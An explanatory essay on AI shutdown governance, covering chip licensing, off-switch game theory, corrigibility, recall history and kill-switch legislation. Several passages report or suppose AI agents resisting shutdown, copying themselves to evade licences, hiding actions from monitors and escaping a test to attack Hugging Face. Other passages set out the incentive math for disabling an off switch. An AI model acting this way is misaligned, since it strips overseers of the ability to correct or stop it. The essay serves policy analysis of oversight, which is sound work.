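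The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator replies with a small file that gives the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of work, and signs it with a secret key. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip and that nobody has used it before. It then permanently records the licence number and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The proposal is called "offline licensing" because the chip never has to connect to a network. The owner could request licences by email.

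In Petrie's example, a licence allows a chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles (its basic ticks), which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second. Regulators may need to use longer licences for security, because the safest way to record used licences is with microscopic fuses that a chip can blow only once, and a chip may have just tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and 100 are free, the licences have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. A regulator that stopped renewing them would then wait up to 18 days for the last chips to halt.

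This mechanism would give governments a way to stop a model that people have already downloaded, which they currently lack. But it would also stop harmless programs, such as a hospital's scheduling software, because the chip can't distinguish them from a dangerous model. It would do nothing about older chips without the mechanism, Chinese chips, or models small enough for a home computer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a milder version in which an unlicensed chip runs at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

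### What exists in 2026

Licensing of this kind is still a proposal. Petrie thought chip makers could deliver a basic version within a year by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and noted that Nvidia's H100 chip appeared to have the necessary security features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the idea a "pause button" and predicts that laws or a treaty would have to require it. Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them.

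American lawmakers have focused on locating chips, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved on 26 March 2026, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to show where the chips are (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). A version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June explicitly does not direct the government to require a "kill switch", and it exempts chips inside the United States (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In November the act was one of three chip measures that might be added to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

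The industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia already offers customers an optional tool that monitors their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to propose in 2027 that anyone operating advanced GPUs should need a licence, which a chip's owner would have to verify before connecting the chip. Foster's account of Nvidia's private view concerns tracking, so it doesn't settle whether licensing is practical.

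### Tampering, outages and political leverage

Owners who want to avoid a licence could load altered firmware, reinstall an older version that lacks the licence check, or tamper with the wires that count the chip's work. Existing chips can block the first two methods. Physical tampering is harder to prevent, but training a large model would require tampering with thousands of chips. Theft of the regulator's secret key would be much worse, because the thief could license every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three.

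An outage in the regulator's licensing system could stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. If licences lasted six days and expired at evenly spaced times, and owners held no spares, a one-day outage would halt about a sixth of the chips. Owners could keep spare licences, but the regulator would then have to wait for those to run out too whenever it wanted to stop the chips. Petrie proposes making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get more, which limits both hoarding and the reserve for an outage.

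Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the outage objection strongly, listing hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that contain its GPUs. This is a good argument against licensing every GPU, but a rule could cover only chips for AI data centres, as the Chip Security Act does. The argument is weaker for those chips, though hospitals increasingly depend on AI data centres too.

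Political leverage is harder to answer. A government that controls renewals could stop another country's data centres during a trade dispute by letting their chip licences expire. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a secret means of access, which the company denied. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties would prevent one government from blocking a renewal alone, if the three were independent. Petrie points out that licensing might also let companies sell chips to customers who can't legally buy them now. Those customers would have to choose between a chip that a foreign government could stop and a weaker one that it couldn't.

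### The off-switch game

Unlike a mine that stops working when its battery runs out, an AI agent might act to keep itself running, for example by persuading someone to renew its licence or by copying itself to a machine that doesn't need one. In tests, some current models have occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though many complied, and the results depended heavily on how their instructions were worded.

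Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and three co-authors looked for a goal that would remove this reason to resist.

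Their game has a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

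Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from her decision. The gain of 4 is the value of learning the facts before choosing, the same quantity that environmental economists calculate for irreversible development.

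People make mistakes, however. If she errs with probability e, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is probably good, waiting is better than acting only when the human's chance of error is lower than the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong.

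| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The result fails in the last row. A robot that is certain of its goal learns nothing from the human. It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge, and it expects to lose 10e by waiting for anyone else, so it does better by disabling the switch. This calculation uses the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the robot is sure that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10, the robot has a reason to disable the switch when people most need it.

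A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But an overconfident robot would also ignore competent adults who try to switch it off.

Designers need to make the robot unsure of what the human wants, but not so unsure that it asks about everything and becomes too slow to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this balance. The original off-switch paper assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and finds that she has no incentive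 to lie. That helps them communicate, but a robot that is already certain of what she wants has no use for the message.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and three colleagues had posed the problem differently in 2015, asking whether designers could give an AI agent with an ordinary goal a shutdown button that it would neither disable nor press itself. They called an agent "corrigible" if it let people correct it or switch it off. Collingridge had used the same word for decisions that people can cheaply correct.

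It is hard to choose how highly an agent should value being shut down. Suppose finishing its task scores 100. If shutdown scores 10, the agent gains by disabling the shutdown button, and if shutdown scores 120, it gains by pressing the button itself or frightening people into pressing it. Soares and his colleagues examined a way to make the two scores equal, which removes the agent's reason to interfere but also leaves it no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken button would lower its score by 1 point, the agent scores 99 by making the repair and 100 by leaving the button broken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the resulting agent as, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

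The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed agents that prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. For example, somebody may shut an agent down at noon, and resisting would reduce its work by 1 point.

| | Shut down at noon | Runs until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't resist | 5 | 10 |
| Resists | 4 | 9 |

If there is an even chance of a shutdown at noon and resisting would certainly prevent it, an ordinary agent resists, because it expects 9 points if it resists and 7.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent has no preference between stopping at noon and running until evening, however many points the evening is worth. It compares only the figures within each column, and it doesn't resist because resisting is worse in both.

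Having no preference between shutdown and continued operation is different from scoring them equally. If an agent values both at exactly 100, a bonus of 1 point for avoiding shutdown is enough to make it resist. An agent's lack of preference doesn't depend on two scores matching exactly, so a small bonus, or a small mistake by its designers, doesn't make it resist.

The argument assumes that an agent has to give something up to resist shutdown, and in practice resisting usually takes some time or effort. If an agent could resist without giving anything up, nothing in its preferences would rule that out. Designers would also have to give a real model these preferences and check that it had them. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in small simulated worlds, where researchers can list every possible outcome, which they can't do for an agent with access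 to the internet.

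## Who should hold the power to order a stop, and under what rules?

Even if an AI agent never resists being switched off, someone still needs the right to switch it off. When the US government wanted to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no law written for stopping AI models, so it used export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a new law, officials will be left with such "ad hoc legal contortions".

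Suppose a hospital technician notices that an AI model is recommending dangerous drug doses. A law would need to let her report this without losing her job, and to make sure the report reaches an official with the authority to act while there is still time. The official needs a rule for when a stop is justified, or she may hesitate too long or act on a hunch. The stop order has to reach every company and hospital that runs the model, and someone other than the developer has to check that they have obeyed. If the technician was wrong, the developer and the hospitals need a quick way to get the model running again.

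Real stops have failed at several of these steps. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach 83 days late. Before the polio vaccine switch, nobody had defined what would count as failure. US regulators who ordered companies to delete models relied largely on the companies' word that they had done so. Drug and car regulators have been ordering stops for much longer, and their records show which steps cause the most trouble.

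### How long drug withdrawals take

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up when each drug went on sale, when someone first reported the side effect that led to its withdrawal, and when a country first withdrew it.

| Median time | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
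| From first report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| From launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson found that reports of side effects now appear sooner after launch, but withdrawals do not consistently follow the reports any faster. Their earlier paper, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), found this even when the reports were of deaths. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950 and withdrawn over deaths, regulators or manufacturers withdrew 38 percent within a year of the first reported death, but took more than two years to withdraw 47 percent.

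Some delay is reasonable. A first report usually describes one patient, who might have fallen ill anyway. A regulator who withdrew every drug at the first report would remove many good ones. But waiting often did not produce much better evidence. In 71 percent of the 462 withdrawals, case reports were still the best evidence available when the first country acted. Doctors also fail to report many side effects, and some manufacturers have withheld data. The study probably understates the problem, because it leaves out harmful drugs that nobody has withdrawn.

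The researchers suggest that regulators consider temporarily suspending or restricting a treatment while they investigate it. A suspension needs less evidence than a permanent withdrawal because a mistake is easier to correct, although patients still need another treatment in the meantime.

### Why four in ten recalled cars go unrepaired

After a product is recalled, the units people already own still have to be fixed or removed from use. US car makers have to write to the owners of recalled cars, normally within 60 days, and offer a free repair. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road safety regulator, examines 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. After five quarters, the major manufacturers had repaired only 61 percent of their recalled vehicles.

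Owners have no legal duty to get the repair. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, many owners don't know about the recall, can't spare the time or don't think the defect is dangerous. Older cars have often changed hands, so the manufacturer may not have the current owner's address.

Recalls are also less successful when owners have to wait for a repair. About 80 percent of the cars were repaired when owners could get the repair within 60 days of the manufacturer reporting the defect, compared with about 50 percent when it took a year. Hard-to-fix defects may differ in other ways, but this delay was also one of the three best predictors of a recall's success in NHTSA's statistical analysis.

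Persistent outreach helps get recalled products repaired. Takata air bags could explode, and had killed 27 people in the United States by 2023. Carmakers contacted owners at least once a month, offered towing, loan cars and repairs at home, and eventually fixed almost 80 percent of the affected vehicles. One carmaker found that repair rates more than doubled when state vehicle offices sent the recall letters.

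Car recalls are easiest when the manufacturer can carry them out by sending new software. These recalls have very high completion rates because the owner has to do almost nothing. The provider of a hosted AI model can likewise stop it without the customer's help. A downloaded model is more like a used car whose owner never gave the manufacturer an address, except that whoever has the model can also make unlimited copies of it.

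Even for cars, the regulator has to rely on the companies' own figures. NHTSA can't verify how many vehicles manufacturers have repaired, or how many they were right to exclude from the total as scrapped, stolen or exported.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, before the attack was public, so the sponsors were not drafting a response to it. This may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly.

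The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others as a hosted service or in a similar way. It would apply only if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expected the revenue threshold to limit the bill mainly to major developers.

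If the threshold applies to each model separately, it would exempt new models because they earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt when the government stopped it three days after its release. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how serious and immediate the risk was, though it could decide not to require them. A company might slow the model, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Such measures would suit a hospital far better than an abrupt shutdown.

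A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
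- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own records, which is more than NHTSA can do for cars.

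A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no end date for the order.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger penalty is far more than the smallest covered company's revenue from its system, about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

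### Which incidents would the bill reach?

An incident doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so researchers can provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a report each time. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so the exclusion might apply to it. One of the models was also unreleased, while the bill concerns systems offered to third parties.

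The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. A clearer rule would end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone who hasn't agreed to the test.

It is also unclear whether the emergency power would have covered Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way for people to misuse the model, but there was no public evidence that it had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or escaped control, or that anyone had died. The bill would leave the government's export-control powers unchanged, so officials who couldn't meet its conditions could still use those older, looser powers.

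In other respects the trigger is very broad. Under the bill, any large system that alters its own safety restrictions without permission counts as having escaped control, even if it does so only once and harms nobody. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which offers some protection, but the secretary also decides what is proportionate.

As of late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to a leadership post, wants Congress to pass it before its term ends in early January, or he will have to reintroduce it. The Senate blocked a similar proposal by Republican John Kennedy in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Democrats will control both houses from January, but before the election President Trump threatened to veto their bills.

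### The European Union's powers and Anthropic's draft

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already allows officials to order a stop. In the Act, "withdrawing" a system means preventing further supply, while "recalling" it means getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

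The duties of these providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The people overseeing these systems must be able to halt them in a safe state, and national authorities can order a system to be withdrawn or recalled within 15 working days. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk requirements until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

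| What a stop needs | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Secretary of homeland security | European Commission |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Information | Report within 15 days | Report serious incidents "without undue delay", for the most capable models |
| Reach | Hosted systems of large companies | Models supplied in the EU |
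| Checking | Audits and inspections | Demands for documents and tests of the model |
| Appeal | The secretary, then a court | EU courts |
| Protection for staff who report | None | EU whistleblower law |

The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, which the US bill allows only for some kinds of incident. But the conditions for acting are vaguer than in the US bill, and the procedure isn't designed to stop a model within hours. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million. The US penalty would reach that amount after 15 days.

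Anthropic has proposed giving judges a larger role. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding some state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

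The test would probably have protected Anthropic from the June order, if the bypass was as minor as the company said. The company clearly has an interest in a strict test. Going to court first need not be slow, since American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. It would be harder to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when much of the evidence is inside the company. Drug regulators could seldom have met such a standard, and by the time a government could, an agent might already have copied itself elsewhere.

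### Who might misuse the power?

Congressman Ted Lieu mainly argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" before an emergency. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by his office, presents the bill as a way to slow or stop systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Representative Moran, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), says AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports the bill, adds that no current law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut those models down.

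Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what the order would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill is quite precise about who could give the order. It is less clear what an order would shut off, because many companies build products on the same model. An order against that model could stop both a bank's fraud checks and a school's tutoring software, even if neither had caused the incident. The bill gives only the company that receives the order a right to challenge it, so the bank and the school would have none.

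Critics of the Fable 5 order worried most about politics. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal dispute. As R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts, Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before.

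CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint, using a mechanism meant for foreign adversaries. The earlier review is the weakest part of this objection, because regulators regularly withdraw drugs they once approved when wider use reveals new problems. The timing and the choice of legal tool are better reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove that officials acted in bad faith. Whether they did would have been easier to settle if they had been required to publish their evidence, or at least show it to a judge. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar complaint, calling export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

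Another fear is that attackers will take over the switch. CyberScoop published an opinion article that called mandatory kill switches a "backdoor" and compared them with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993, with a copy of every key held for investigators. Researchers found a flaw in the chip, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it.

The comparison is only partly fair. Under Lieu's bill, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no shutdown key. Providers of hosted models can already shut them down, so an attacker who controlled their systems could do so today. The risk would grow if a later rule let the government stop models remotely, because attackers could steal that access, as they could have stolen abort codes for missiles. Even then, an attack would cause only a temporary outage, provided the weights were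 safe.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes as science fiction a scenario in which an AI system changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its operators. A shutdown command sent through those servers would fail, so the operators would need another way to stop the system, such as cutting the power at the data centre.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the debate has the wrong focus and would rather make monitoring compulsory. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that nobody can shut down. He is right that a switch is useless if nobody notices the problem, as in the Medicare breach. But a monitoring requirement wouldn't establish who has the legal authority to order a stop, which was the issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

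Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would do some of what Gates wants. Its sponsors, Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, want national standards for tracking AI agents and verifying who built and runs them. With such standards in place, Hugging Face might have learned during the attack whose agents were responsible. Agents that hid their identity would be harder to trace.

### Two signatures and an expiry date

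One protection against abuse is to require two people to approve an order. Suppose an official approves 90 percent of justified stops and, by mistake or under pressure, 10 percent of unjustified ones. If two such officials judge independently and both must agree, the share of unjustified stops that go through falls to

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent.

But the share of justified stops that go through also falls, to

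0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent.

The government would then miss 19 percent of real dangers instead of 10 percent. This trade-off is worthwhile if most requests are unjustified or a wrongful stop does great damage, but not if a missed danger could kill thousands.

The gain also depends on the two signers being independent. The president appoints the secretary of homeland security, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and can dismiss all of them. Requiring all three to sign would protect against one official's mistake, or a thief with one official's credentials, but would do little to stop a president who wanted to punish a company. A judge, or an agency head whom the president can't easily dismiss, would be a better second signer. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a permanent AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by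 the industry or others with an interest in its decisions.

A short time limit would reduce the damage from a mistake without slowing a justified stop. For example, the secretary could order a stop alone, but the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. This reverses the default in Lieu's bill, under which the model stays off if the secretary does nothing. The time limit also resembles the temporary suspensions that Onakpoya and his colleagues recommend for drugs. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend the Fable 5 order in court by 19 June. Instead, it chose when to lift the order, and did so on 30 June.

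Narrower triggers would also help if the law matched them to the size of the measure. Evidence that an agent had hidden its actions might justify suspending one account or disabling one ability. A shutdown affecting millions of users could require evidence of serious harm or a credible risk of it within days.

None of these changes would encourage anyone to report a fault. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model has to give the government grounds for shutting the model down, while a competitor that doesn't look for flaws has nothing to report. Lieu's bill helps a little by counting voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when the department sets a penalty. American aviation goes further. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA programme within ten days usually escape a penalty. An AI law could do the same for companies that report early, protect employees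 who report when their company won't, and use the mildest measure that works.

### Orders stop at the border

Of the 462 drugs in the 2016 study, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and some other countries kept it on sale with a new label. Patients can differ between countries, so these decisions weren't all mistakes. But African countries withdrew an average of about 1.2 drugs each, compared with 6.2 for European countries, and many African countries lacked the staff to monitor side effects.

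An AI model can cross a border more easily than a drug. If an American company hosts a model, the US government can make the company stop serving it to customers everywhere, as it did with Fable 5. The European Commission can make the same company withdraw the model in Europe, but has no authority over the company's American customers. Neither can order a Chinese company to stop serving people in China. Once users have downloaded a model, each government can act only against those within its own territory, if it can find them.

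Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop advanced AI from spreading, but can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. The first claim seems right for abilities that open-weight models match within months. But export controls worked very quickly against the one company that had to obey them.

That power worries foreign customers, who had no say in the June order. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans shouldn't read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The order's wording supports him, since it barred all foreign nationals. But the intention makes little difference to a European hospital that loses its software. Giving allied governments advance notice, and essential users time to switch to a fallback, would have reduced the harm with little loss of security.

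International agreements could extend a stop beyond one country, but current proposals are a long way from doing so. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The alerts would provide useful information, but the Call sets no deadlines for them, so a company could send one 83 days late without breaking its promise. The Call also sets no common risk limits that could trigger a stop. The United States and China, the two countries best placed to order a stop, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

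The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could reach far more of the industry than the Paris Call. It could also supply much of the information and checking that a stop requires. But the announced topics don't include who may order a stop, what would trigger one, or whether one country would enforce another's order.

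Governments are unlikely to let foreigners switch off their companies' models, but the Montreal Protocol worked by having each member control its own producers. A Manchester Compact could start with two smaller steps. Each government could name an office that answers at any hour and has the authority to stop a model at home. The compact could also require companies to report a serious breach abroad to the affected country's office within a day or two, instead of emailing a public inbox as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.
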